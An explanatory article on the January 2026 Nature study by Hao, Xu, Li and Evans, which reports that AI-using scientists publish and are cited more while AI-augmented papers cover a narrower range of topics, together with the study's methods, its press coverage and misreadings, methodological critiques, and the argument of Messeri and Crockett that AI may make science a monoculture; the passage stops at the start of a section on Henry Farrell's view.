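# Does AI narrow science? Reactions to the January 2026 Nature study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans

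## What the Nature study measured and found

Scientists have used artificial intelligence (AI) since at least the 1980s. The early tools were statistical programs that learned from data how to sort or predict. Deep neural networks followed in the 2010s, and since 2023 researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write and answer in ordinary language, such as the model behind ChatGPT. AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its makers a share of a 2024 Nobel Prize. AI can help each scientist do more work but still narrow science as a whole if they all turn to the same subjects, because research will then cover fewer topics.

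In January 2026, *Nature* published a large statistical study of whether AI narrows science (*Nature* 649, 1237, as cited by Physics World). It was written by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. The team first circulated a manuscript in 2024 and later extended the data to 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists who use AI publish more papers, collect more citations and lead projects earlier than those who do not. But papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, and the later papers that build on them cite one another less.

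According to Zou (2026), in *Study says AI narrows research focus*, the project began because the team was puzzled that prominent AI breakthroughs were arriving quickly while disruptive discoveries, which turn a field in a new direction, were in documented decline.

### The papers and the three eras

The data come from OpenAlex, an open database of research publications that grew out of Microsoft Academic Graph and held 265.7 million papers in March 2025. Hao and colleagues kept the English-language journal and conference papers from 1980 to 2025 that had complete titles and abstracts and belonged to six natural sciences: biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. That left 41,298,433 papers. Medicine (24.3 million) and biology (18.4 million) make up most of the set, while geology has 2.4 million. The six counts add up to more than the total because OpenAlex places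 some papers in several disciplines.

The team excluded computer science and mathematics because most papers that invent or improve AI methods appear there, and the question was what happens when other sciences adopt AI. The study also does not cover the social sciences and humanities.

Hao and colleagues divide the 45 years into three eras. The machine learning era runs from 1980 to 2014. The deep learning era, from 2015 to 2022, begins with ResNet, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with very many layers. The generative era begins in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Only 4,797,614 of the papers date from the generative era, so most of the evidence predates ChatGPT.

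### How the team picked out the AI papers

Hao and colleagues had 41 million papers, too many to read, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, to identify the ones that used AI. They built it on BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapt for sorting text. One copy of the model processed each paper's title and another processed its abstract. Each copy estimated the probability that the paper used AI, and the team averaged the two estimates.

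The team trained the classifier in two stages because it needed examples of both AI and non-AI papers, and no list of AI papers in the natural sciences existed. In the first stage, the team took eight well-known AI journals and conferences, such as *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the International Conference on Machine Learning, and used the 26,165 papers in them that also belonged to one of the six sciences as positive examples. A random 1% of the remaining papers served as the 291,035 negative examples. The resulting model was rough, but good enough to scan all of OpenAlex for more venues that publish mostly AI work. In the second stage, the team counted as an AI venue any outlet with more than 100 papers and an average AI probability above 80%, along with any outlet that had "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its name. From these, the team drew a better set of 31,311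 positive and 231,258 negative examples and trained the model again. This procedure meant the team didn't have to choose a list of trigger words by hand.

To check the classifier, twelve people with experience in AI research labelled 1,320 randomly chosen papers, three people to each paper, without seeing the classifier's labels. They agreed with one another almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.964, where 1 is complete agreement). Measured against the majority label, the classifier's F1-score was 0.875, where 1 is perfect. This score combines the share of flagged papers that really use AI with the share of real AI papers that the classifier flags. It was lowest for the machine learning era, at 0.852, and close to 0.9 for the other two. Hao and colleagues give an example of a mistake, a 2006 geoscience paper that had nothing to do with AI. The classifier apparently flagged it because of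 the words "representing" and "deep", the second of which described a degree of uncertainty.

The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI-augmented, and the rest of the study depends on them. The label covers many methods that a reader in 2026 might not think of as AI. Among the most common are support vector machines, which sort data by drawing a boundary between groups, and principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few. Convolutional neural networks, which analyse images, are the most common method from 2016 on. LLMs enter the top ten in 2023 and rank third by 2025. A chemist who asked ChatGPT to polish a paragraph and didn't mention it in the abstract would not count as an AI user.

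Adoption has grown fast from this small base. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of AI-augmented papers in geology rose 10.7-fold, and the share of researchers who use AI rose 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics. Growth rates followed their earlier trend for some time after ChatGPT's release, then rose sharply. The delay is consistent with new methods taking time to pass through peer review.

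### What AI users gain

Hao and colleagues sorted 5,377,346 researchers by whether they had ever published an AI-augmented paper. Those who had produced 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. An AI-augmented paper collects 98.7% more citations a year than other papers, on average, and the advantage lasts for decades after publication. This does not seem to be the usual pattern for a fashionable technology, since papers with "nano" in the title eventually fell back to the same citation level as other papers.

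Scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive, and the team addressed this in two ways. First, they restricted the comparison to people with long, unbroken publication records, which excluded those who wrote a paper or two and left. Then they compared 11,019 researchers who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts over their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI group was receiving 24.45% more citations annually. In a parallel comparison matched on early output, AI users published 9.61% more papers.

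| Who is compared | Papers a year, AI users relative to others | Citations a year, AI users relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 3.02 times | 4.84 times |
| At least five consecutive years of publishing | 2.40 times | 3.88 times |
| At least ten consecutive years of publishing | 2.41 times | 4.31 times |
| Matched on the first three years, measured in the tenth | 1.10 times | 1.24 times |

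Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. They base this on the matched groups and on a second cohort of 9,837 scientists who started using AI in their fifth year. The contribution they can show this way is much smaller than the headline ratios.

To study leadership, the team called a scientist "junior" until their first paper as last author and "established" from then on, because in most natural sciences the last author is the person who ran the project. Alphabetical author lists would break this rule, but the team estimated that only 1.58% of papers use them by design. They then followed 2,282,029 people who had started out as junior scientists.

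To estimate how long junior scientists take to become established, Hao and colleagues assumed that each one who eventually does so has the same chance in any given year. The share still waiting after t years then falls as e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate, and the average wait is 1/λ + 1 years because the team had excluded careers of a single year. The curve fits the data closely. AI users wait an average of 7.33 years (λ of about 0.158), which is 1.37 years less than the 8.70 for others (λ of about 0.130). Junior AI users also had a 45% probability of becoming established at all, which the team reports as 13.64% higher than for their peers. This last result is statistically weak, since it met even a lax threshold (p below 0.2) in only four of the six disciplines.

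Teams behind AI-augmented papers have 1.33 fewer people on average, and most of the difference is in junior scientists. Teams using AI average 1.99 junior members, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on teams without it. The gap is smaller for established members, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Junior scientists who use AI advance faster, but their teams have fewer junior positions. AI users in North America and the Asia-Pacific region drop out of academia less often than their peers, but this benefit is much smaller in Africa and South America. Women also gain less from using AI than men do.

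### Measuring how much ground papers cover

The narrowing result depends on measuring how wide a range of subjects a set of papers covers. Hao and colleagues used embeddings for this. Counting subject labels would be crude, since one label can cover very different work. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a text, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that each paper has 768 of them instead of two. Two papers on the folding of the same protein would lie close together, and both would lie far from a paper on volcanic rock.

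The embeddings came from SPECTER2, a family of models that Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues built for scientific documents and described in *SciRepEval* (2022). Their training data included citations, so the distance between papers on the map partly reflects which papers cite which.

With papers turned into points, breadth becomes a question of geometry. Hao and colleagues define the knowledge extent of a set of n papers in two steps. They first find the centre of the set, the centroid, by averaging the positions:

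c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here each p is the embedding of one paper. Then they measure the straight-line distance from every paper to that centre and keep the largest:

KE = the maximum of ‖pᵢ − c‖ over all n papers

Hao, Xu, Li and Evans use "diameter" for the distance from the centre to the edge of the region that the papers cover, which in geometry would normally be called a radius.

For example, suppose each paper has two coordinates instead of 768, and four papers lie at (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (7, 5). The first coordinates average 3 and the second average 2, so the centre is (3, 2). The distances from the centre are about 2.83, 1.41, 1 and 5. The knowledge extent is the largest distance alone, which is 5. If a paper at (3, 1), near the others, replaces the one at (7, 5), the centre moves to (2, 1), the distances become about 1.41, 0, 1 and 1, and the knowledge extent drops to 1.41.

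A larger set of papers tends to have a greater knowledge extent because it has more chances to include something unusual, and papers without AI outnumber AI-augmented papers by more than a hundred to one. To account for this, the team drew 1,000 papers of each kind at random within each discipline, computed the knowledge extent of both samples, and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

The median knowledge extent of the AI-augmented batches was 4.63% smaller than that of the batches without AI. All six disciplines showed a contraction, and when the team divided the sciences into more than 200 sub-fields, over 70% of those did too. The 4.63% is a difference between two distances on the map. It does not measure how many topics scientists have abandoned or how science changed after AI arrived.

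Knowledge extent measures how far a batch of papers reaches, but not how the papers are distributed within that range. The team therefore also calculated entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things are spread, which is lower when papers cluster in a few areas. The Methods section gives no formula for the version they used. In every discipline, the AI-augmented papers had lower entropy, so they were more clustered as well as covering a smaller range.

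Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways and found the contraction each time. They restricted it to the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective database. They compressed the 768 coordinates to 135, which keep 90% of the variation, and they measured distance by the angle between embeddings rather than straight-line distance. They also analyzed the generative era separately.

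### Fewer links among the papers that follow

Hao and colleagues also measured how widely the work that builds on each paper spreads. They grouped each paper with the later papers that cite it, which they call a paper family, and used nearly the same formula as before, except that distances run from the original paper instead of the average position. Families that grow from an AI-augmented paper spread 3.46% wider than the families of other papers. This counts against a natural explanation for the narrowing, that each AI-augmented paper gives rise to a tight cluster of similar work.

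Papers that use AI collectively cover less ground than papers that don't, but the research citing an individual AI paper covers more. The team infers that the narrowing cannot come from a limit on what each AI-augmented paper can inspire. They then examined how each paper and the papers that cite it relate to one another.

The measure they used is follow-on engagement: how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. Picture an original paper P and four later ones, A, B, C and D, in order of date, all of which cite P. On a sheet of paper, P sits in the middle with a line to each of the four. Now add the possible lines among the four themselves. B could cite A; C could cite A and B; D could cite all three. That makes six possible citations. If B in fact cites A, C cites B, and D cites A, then three of the six exist and follow-on engagement is 50%. If only B cites A and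 the others ignore one another, it is about 17%, and the drawing looks like a star with P at its centre. In general, for n citing papers with k citations among them:

EG = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Follow-on engagement, or how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other, was 22% lower for AI-augmented papers than for others. This is a relative difference, so if the papers citing an ordinary paper made 10 out of every 100 possible citations to each other, those citing an AI-augmented paper would make about 8. These rates are roughly realistic, since in a sample of 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same work, just under 9% also cite each other.

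Earlier research had linked dense mutual citation with emerging fields, where people respond to one another's work and a shared subject takes shape. A star-shaped pattern, in which papers cite the same famous result but not each other, suggests that many people are using that result separately. Hao and colleagues use the term "lonely crowds" for such topics, which have many researchers but little exchange among them.

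They looked for signs that the lack of exchange leads to duplicated work. Pairs of papers that share a source but do not cite each other are usually farther apart on the map than pairs that do, by 18.11% at the median. This is unsurprising, since authors have less reason to cite work on a distant subject. But the closest pairs without a mutual citation were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs with one. The team interprets these very close pairs as cases where researchers did much the same work without knowing of each other. The comparison does not separate AI-augmented work from the rest, so the link to AI is an inference that less mutual citation around AI-augmented papers should lead to more of these accidental overlaps.

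Citations are also spread more unequally among AI-augmented papers than among other papers. The top 22.2% of AI-augmented papers receive 80% of the group's citations. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality on a scale from 0, if every paper has the same number of citations, to nearly 1, if a single paper has them all. It is 0.754 for AI-augmented papers and 0.690 for others.

### How the authors interpret the results, and the limits they state

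Hao and colleagues think AI narrows science because its methods need plenty of data, which leads scientists who use them to topics where large datasets already exist. To test this, they divided the sciences into 1,883 topics and scored each by how often words such as "data" and "dataset" appear in the titles and abstracts of its papers. Topics with higher scores had a larger share of AI-augmented papers. The correlation, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.24 for papers from before 2015. It rose to 0.36 for 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 from 2023 on, as models grew.

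Other explanations had less support. The share of AI-augmented papers in a topic had almost no correlation with the citations or disruptiveness of the topic's other papers, or with how much funders favoured the topic. The team also sorted topics into ten tiers by each of these factors, and by amount of data, then compared papers with and without AI within each tier. AI-augmented papers covered a narrower range in every tier. So something about AI-augmented work keeps it closer together, even among topics with similar amounts of data.

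From this, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans conclude that science is working "under the lamp post", like the man in the old joke who looks for his lost keys where the light is good. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are inherently scarce, would be among those neglected. They also describe "collective hill-climbing", in which researchers all climb the same popular mountain by the same route and nobody looks for a higher one. The group's own summary, the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, describes the mechanism as an accelerating shift in AI use toward abundant data. A statement from the University of Chicago adds that scientists have a motive to work in such areas because they can show measurable progress on accepted benchmarks.

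Hao and colleagues use disruption scores as further evidence that AI narrows science. A paper scores high on disruption when later work cites it without also citing its sources, as if it had made them obsolete. AI-augmented papers score lower than others despite being cited more, and the team concludes that AI mostly completes existing fields and seldom opens new ones. They acknowledge that concentration has benefits too, since overlapping attention may help scientists replicate results and reach solid, practical answers sooner. But they worry about the balance because the career rewards all favour concentration, and they want AI that helps gather new kinds of data as well as analyse existing data.

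Hao et al. separately examined whether breadth is good for a field. Across 252 sub-fields, knowledge extent, their measure of breadth, had almost no correlation with either citations or disruption. They take this to mean that covering many topics does not dilute a sub-field's efforts, and argue that it probably helps because it gives researchers more directions to choose from.

The authors note that their classifier misses subtle uses of AI and any use not mentioned in the title or abstract, and that AI may have spread differently in the fields they excluded. They call the findings for the generative era preliminary because few years have passed since 2023 and papers take time to appear. That period is also too short to track careers, so the leadership results don't cover scientists who began their careers using chatbots.

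Finally, Hao and colleagues write that, despite "consistently suggestive evidence", they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage between AI adoption and scientific impact". This caveat is about impact, the career side of the study. The results present the narrowing as an association, which could arise because AI draws scientists toward crowded topics or because scientists in crowded topics were the most likely to adopt AI.

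## How the press and other scientists received it

### The preprint and its first coverage

Journalists began reporting on the study before *Nature* published it, because the team had posted a preprint, a manuscript made public before peer review, in December 2024. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covered nearly 68 million papers. One early report was Gizmodo's *AI Could Be Making Scientists Less Creative*. Evans told Gizmodo that he was surprised by how much AI helped people stay in science and advance. He compared the narrowing of science's focus with his 2008 finding in *Science* that as journals moved online, researchers cited fewer papers, from fewer journals, and favoured recent work. Evans uses AI heavily himself and was not asking scientists to give it up, but he wanted funders, companies and universities to keep some money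 for research that doesn't use it.

*Nature* received the manuscript on 2 January 2025 and accepted it on 14 November. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a smaller set of papers for the final version, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, and many of the results changed.

| | Preprint, December 2024 | *Nature*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 67,930,490 | 41,298,433 |
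| AI-augmented papers | 1,068,694 (1.57%) | 310,957 (0.75%) |
| Papers a year, AI users relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
| Citations a year, AI users relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| Average wait to lead a project, AI users and others | 6.84 and 10.90 years | 7.33 and 8.70 years |
| Junior scientists' chance of becoming established, AI users relative to others | 32.01% higher | 13.64% higher |
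| Knowledge extent of AI-augmented papers | 4.96% smaller | 4.63% smaller |
| Follow-on engagement around AI-augmented papers | 24.40% lower | 22% lower |

The career results changed a lot between the two versions. AI users' lead in output grew, while their head start in reaching leadership shrank from about four years to 1.37. The two results about narrowing hardly changed, although the final version had fewer than a third as many AI-augmented papers. This supports the study's finding, since the contraction does not seem to depend on exactly which papers the team included. But the team measured breadth the same way both times, so a flaw in the measure would affect both versions.

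### From January to August 2026

The paper came out on 14 January 2026. *Science* covered it, as Zou noted in China Daily two weeks later. Dolgin also covered it for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in *AI Boosts Research Careers but Flattens Scientific Discovery*, writing that AI was turning scientists into "publishing machines" and steering them into the same crowded areas of research. On 23 January the technology forum Slashdot posted an extract from the article under the same headline, and the post drew more than 60 comments.

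In the extract, Evans says the pattern is, "if anything", intensifying. The paper partly supports this. The link between AI use and data-rich topics strengthened from one era to the next, but Hao and colleagues describe their results for the years since 2023 only as consistent with earlier periods.

Science magazines then covered the study. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reported that physicists who use AI receive an average of 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who don't. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* was more cautious, reporting that AI tools "may narrow" research to the areas with the most data.

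The study reached a general audience in the United States on 17 February through National Public Radio (NPR). Riddle (2026), in *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, reported that the researchers had analysed existing work and so could not say for sure that AI had caused the patterns they found. In the same broadcast, Evans went further than the paper, saying that this way of using AI was keeping scientists from starting new research on problems such as climate change, water scarcity and rare diseases. The paper's example of a neglected subject is the origins of natural phenomena, where data are inherently scarce. If the team is right that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plentiful data, it should draw them towards climate research, which has enormous datasets.

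By spring the authors were talking more about remedies. Brown (2026) interviewed Evans and Xu for *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, an article on a Danish science news site. Evans said it is fine if some scientists use AI to get more out of large datasets, but if everyone does, they will compete over performance differences too small to matter. He described this as AI's recent history and said that it "does not have to go there".

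Xu explained why a more general kind of AI might spread more evenly across science. When he asks lecture audiences who would find AlphaFold useful in their own projects, few raise their hands, but 80 to 90% say yes when he offers them a junior PhD student instead. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, which suits a few subjects, while an assistant that can do a beginner's work would suit most of them. The answers show demand for such an assistant, but scientists who had one could still all choose the same problems.

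The study received more coverage in the summer. Tech Times reported it on 9 June as if it were new. Later that month, an Israeli science site covered it alongside an opinion article in *Nature* about scientific monoculture, in which most researchers share the same tools, methods and questions. The site's headline, *יותר מאמרים, פחות רעיונות* (בליזובסקי, 2026), translates as "More papers, fewer ideas?" On 25 August, the Chinese business site Huxiu ran an essay on how science finds new questions that mentioned the study.

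### Comments on the evidence

Most people who responded took the narrowing as established and discussed what it meant. The newsletter Programmable Mutter published a more searching objection to the study's method. The classifier identifies AI-augmented papers by the language of their titles and abstracts, so the papers it selects tend to share technical terms such as "neural network". The embedding model then uses the same titles and abstracts to place papers on the map. Papers that share vocabulary will lie closer together, and the study counts closeness as narrowness. A paper on heart failure and one on asteroids might therefore look more alike than they are because both describe training a neural network.

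This is a serious objection, and the team's main robustness checks do not rule it out. Hao and colleagues changed the database, compressed the coordinates and measured distance by angle, but all these checks, like their entropy result, start from the same embeddings. One could test the objection by removing the AI terms from the abstracts and recomputing the embeddings, or by checking whether papers that share some other technique, such as electron microscopy, are also less spread out than a random batch. If they are, the contraction might be a feature of any group of papers defined by a method.

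The newsletter goes too far, however, in presenting the closeness as true "by definition". Shared vocabulary brings papers closer together, but how much is an empirical matter, and other differences between the papers could outweigh it. In a minority of the 200-odd sub-fields, AI-augmented papers covered at least as much ground as the others, which would be odd if the method guaranteed the result. Some of the 4.63% could come from wording, but the objection doesn't establish how much.

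The same passage in Programmable Mutter raises the possibility of a selection effect. AI suits some research areas better than others, and those areas may have been a narrower set to begin with. A Slashdot reader made a similar point about careers. The reader said that senior researchers who run very large consortia collect a lot of data and use AI to process it. In that case they already had the big project before they used AI, and comparing them with early-career scientists is, in the reader's words, comparing "apples" with "pears". Hao and colleagues anticipated this objection for careers by matching scientists on their early records, but they had no equivalent way to estimate how wide a range of topics the same scientists would have covered without AI.

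### Comments on what it means

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Riddle that people who have AI go looking for problems to use it on, like someone with a hammer looking for nails. He gave the example of AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind tool that predicts how DNA sequences affect gene regulation. He had tried it and found that interpreting its predictions was more trouble than it was worth, though he called the company's earlier AlphaFold "a real breakthrough". He tells his students to begin with a problem that matters. Žiga Avsec of DeepMind replied that AlphaGenome could help to identify the genetic variants behind rare diseases and to design new treatments.

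Salzberg's account makes the lamp-post explanation easier to believe, because he describes from experience how scientists can end up choosing questions to suit a tool. But it is one scientist's opinion of two programs. Even if AlphaGenome is disappointing, AI-augmented papers could still cover as wide a range of topics as other papers.

Writers outside the study mostly used it to support a larger argument. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, published in the Royal Society of Biology's magazine, Requarth (2026) cited the study against the expectation that AI will revolutionise discovery. Huxiu's (虎嗅网) *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* ("The hardest thing for AI for Science to learn is to change the question", 2026) argues that when answers become easy to get, the scarce skill is noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question. That may well be right, but a measure of the distance between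 papers cannot show whether their questions are well framed.

Several Slashdot readers blamed the pressure to publish. One described a loop in which scientists use AI to publish more, the total number of papers rises, and everyone then has to publish still more to stand out. The study found that AI users do publish more, which fits the first step, but it did not test whether their extra papers put pressure on everyone else.

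### How the 4.63% became a fall in all of science

The most common mistake in the coverage was to report a difference between two groups of papers as a change in science as a whole. The clearest case is Huxley's *AI vs Science*, which reported that the range of topics being studied had shrunk by 4.63% "in recent years", under a heading stating that science as a system is degrading. Requarth wrote that the collective range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5%, and the Huxiu essay described the range as shrinking as AI is adopted.

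The figure compares equally large batches of papers with and without AI. If a field had 10,000 papers, roughly 75 would use AI, going by the proportion in the study. Those 75 may be closer together in topic than 75 of the others would be, but the other 9,925 still cover whatever they covered before. The field as a whole would narrow only if scientists had given up unusual topics to do AI work, and the study did not measure what they would otherwise have studied. It would also be surprising if a method used in fewer than one paper in a hundred had narrowed the whole of science by 5%.

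The journalists had some excuse for this reading, because Hao and colleagues write in the abstract that "AI adoption shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". Adoption happens over time, and "topics studied" sounds like everything scientists work on. Someone who read only the abstract could not have known that the number compares two groups. In the body of the paper, the authors add "compared with conventional research" to the same figure and write that AI research "is associated with" the contraction.

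"Volume", which NPR repeated, is also an unfortunate word, because knowledge extent is a radius. In three dimensions, shortening a ball's radius by 4.63% reduces its volume by about 13%. In the 768 dimensions of the study's map, the reduction in volume would be so extreme as to be meaningless. Most listeners would also wrongly take "the volume of topics" to mean the number of topics.

Between the preprint and the *Nature* version, Hao and colleagues made the wording less careful in the abstract and a section heading, but more careful in the text below that heading, which fewer people would read. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that "AI-augmented research" contracts the range of topics, which at least names the right group of papers. In *Nature* they changed this to "AI adoption". They also changed the section heading from one in which AI usage "is associated with" a contraction to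 "AI contracts science's focus". In the text below it, they changed a claim that AI research shrinks knowledge extent to a claim that the two are associated.

The University of Chicago's announcement, *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, then added to the confusion. It repeated the abstract's claim that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied, but added the word "overall". It also gave the citation advantage as 4.85 times instead of the paper's 4.84, and rounded the head start in leadership to 1.4 years. Huxley gives both figures, which suggests its writer worked from the announcement or from something based on it.

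Some outlets got the comparison right. Gizmodo wrote that researchers using AI covered 5% less ground "compared to researchers that didn't use AI", which is close to what the team measured, though the team compared papers rather than researchers. Others were inconsistent. Tech Times' *AI Tools Boost Scientists' Output but Narrow Their Focus, Nature Study Finds* (2026) says in a summary line that AI is shrinking the range of questions that science as a whole pursues, while its subheading correctly says that researchers who use AI cluster around fewer topics.

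### From follow-on engagement to "collaboration"

Descriptions of the 22% figure, which concerns citations among papers that share a source, changed more gradually. Hao and colleagues' abstract described it as a decrease in "scientists' engagement with one another". Huxley described it as a decline in interactions, including scholarly discussions. By June, an opinion article in *Nature*, *Will AI spark a scientific Renaissance*, linked AI use to "a 22% drop in collaboration".

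Follow-on engagement does not measure collaboration in the usual sense of working together. It rises when a laboratory cites a rival it has never spoken to in order to dispute its results, and it may fall when close colleagues build on the same famous paper in different directions. The citing papers need not use AI either, so the 22% partly describes scientists who have never used it. The study's finding that teams behind AI-augmented papers are 19.29% smaller is closer to collaboration, but a smaller team may simply need fewer people for the same work. The opinion article's phrase "linked to" at least avoids claiming causation.

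### Other errors

The reader who submitted the story to Slashdot said that the papers scientists wrote with AI were, on average, "less useful". Hao and colleagues did not measure usefulness. Their closest measure was citations, a crude sign that other scientists found something to use, and AI-augmented papers received almost twice as many as others. The AI-augmented papers scored lower on disruption, but a paper can be very useful without making earlier work obsolete.

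A less obvious error exaggerates how much using AI helps a scientist's career. Brown reported that AI users published about three times as many papers as "comparable peers" and received nearly five times the citations. Those ratios come from comparing all AI users with everyone else, and the advantage was much smaller when the team matched scientists on their early careers.

Physics World mistakenly tied the "almost 5%" narrowing to a random sample of 10,000 papers, a harmless error. The team used that sample to draw an illustrative map, and calculated the figure, 4.63%, from a thousand repeated draws in each discipline. But Physics World also ended its report with OpenAI's count of nearly 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics, which could leave readers thinking that the study was about chatbots. At least one Slashdot commenter did assume that "current AI"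 meant language models, and explained the narrowing by saying that they only rearrange what people already know. Most of the papers behind the 4.63% date from before ChatGPT, and many used methods that generate no text.

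## The case that AI is making science a monoculture

The idea of a scientific monoculture comes from farming, where planting a single crop makes a farm more productive but lets one disease destroy the whole harvest. Messeri and Crockett applied the idea to AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), almost two years before the *Nature* study appeared. They define a scientific monoculture as a field's wide adoption of one approach to producing knowledge at the expense of alternatives, which leaves its researchers with the same blind spots.

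The worry about monoculture is broader than a worry about fewer topics, because scientists could study as many subjects as ever and still form a monoculture if they all studied them in the same way. Some critics blame the tools that scientists share, while others blame the kind of paper that gets past peer review, the fashion for studying AI itself, or automated workflows that many laboratories copy. Any of these could happen without the others, and the *Nature* data are much more relevant to some than to others.

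### Tools that everyone shares

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, reviewed what scientists hoped AI would do and found four roles. As an "Oracle", AI would read and summarise the literature and suggest hypotheses. As a "Surrogate", it would generate data that are hard to collect, for example by standing in for people in a psychology experiment. As a "Quant", it would analyse datasets too large or complex for people, and as an "Arbiter", it would review papers or predict which results will replicate. Each role creates demand for the others. Surrogates would produce more data than scientists could analyse without Quants, and the extra papers would then need Arbiters to judge them and Oracles to summarise them.

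On this argument, AI could narrow science even if the tools work well. When a method is cheaper, faster or more prestigious than the alternatives, it spreads, and so do the questions it can answer. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from social science. When researchers moved their studies online, they relied more on self-reports, which are easy to collect on a web page, and less on measures of behaviour. AI could have a similar effect on a larger scale by favouring questions that scientists can put into numbers and answer with a prediction. Messeri and Crockett call this a monoculture of knowing.

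Shared tools also contain hidden choices. To build a tool that measures political ideology in millions of online posts, someone has to decide which posts to train it on and what counts as conservative. Such a tool can require dozens or even hundreds of these judgements, which can lead different researchers to different conclusions from the same data. Teams without the resources to build their own tool adopt one that has been successful elsewhere and inherit its choices without seeing them. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, an interview with both researchers, Crockett said that this is especially risky with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, because one error could affect the many fields that use them.

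Messeri and Crockett are also concerned about who does the research. They cite evidence that teams whose members think differently are better at solving problems, and that the topics scientists choose correlate with their race and gender. In *AI Will Not Kill Science*, a response to their paper, Travis accepts that a diverse field wastes effort on bad ideas. Such a field is also more likely to come up with good ones. If AI replaces human thinkers, a single standpoint could replace many, which Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowers. They compare it to the time when scientists came from such similar backgrounds that they mistook their shared viewpoint for an unbiased one.

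Messeri and Crockett think scientists may not notice a monoculture, and so may not correct it, because AI encourages illusions of understanding, in which people believe they understand more than they do.

One of these is the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain something in more detail than one really can. For example, if a program predicts with 97% accuracy which patients will relapse, a doctor who uses it may feel that they understand why patients relapse, even though the program may rely on patterns that have little to do with the cause. Psychologists have found that people who look up explanations online similarly overestimate their own knowledge.

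The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that a field is exploring all the hypotheses it could test, when it is exploring only those that suit AI tools. For example, psychologists who used an LLM to study loneliness in online posts might test hundreds of ideas in a month and could easily overlook that none of them concerned lonely people who never post.

The illusion of objectivity is the belief that AI has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it reflects its training data and the people who built it. Research that uses language models in place of human participants is open to this mistake. In one case that Scientific American describes, computer scientists ran ChatGPT through Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an authority figure told them to. Of the simulated participants, 75% gave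 shocks of 300 volts or more, a result similar to the human one. The model's training text probably included many descriptions of Milgram's results, so the similarity may not be evidence about people in general.

The *Nature* study supports the monoculture of knowing more strongly than it supports any other part of the case. AI-augmented papers cluster around data-rich topics, as one would expect if scientists chose questions to suit the tool, though Hao and colleagues could not establish whether those scientists gave up other questions to do so.

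The Nature study offers less evidence about a monoculture of knowers. It found that AI-augmented papers have smaller teams, but it did not measure how differently team members think. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which surveyed 1,260 social scientists early that year, is more informative about who is adopting the newest tools. It covers coding agents, such as Anthropic's own Claude Code, which write and run analysis code by themselves. Twice as many researchers with typically male names used them as researchers with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than those elsewhere. If agents raise their users' output, more of the literature will come from these groups.

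A database of papers can't show whether scientists have these illusions, because it doesn't record what they believe about their own understanding. To test for the illusion of exploratory breadth, someone would have to ask scientists how much of the possible ground they think their field covers, then compare their answers with an independent measure. Most of the existing evidence is indirect and comes from online participants and students. Messeri and Crockett present the illusions of breadth and objectivity as predictions.

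Messeri and Crockett also concede that new tools always tend to create monocultures when scientists rush to use them. They think AI is worse because it applies to so many fields and because people treat it as a superhuman colleague. But its breadth could also work against a monoculture, because a tool that helps with almost anything is less likely to draw scientists towards particular questions than a tool that does one thing well. In 2024 Crockett said that AI tools could not address research on human thought and behaviour. By January 2026 a coding agent was replicating a study of how people vote, so the range of questions AI can help with has grown since 2024.

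The design of the tools matters too. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, by Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, reports simulations in which AI that gave everyone the same advice was harmful under most conditions, while advice tailored to each team preserved or increased diversity. Messeri and Crockett do not think a monoculture is inevitable either. Crockett wants funders, editors and universities to support varied research and, if necessary, to protect money for work that AI cannot do.

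### Papers that follow a template

Henry Farrell, a political scientist who has written papers with Evans, attributes the problem to the kind of paper that scientists have learned to write. In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, published in Programmable Mutter, he argues that LLMs will speed up a process that began without them.

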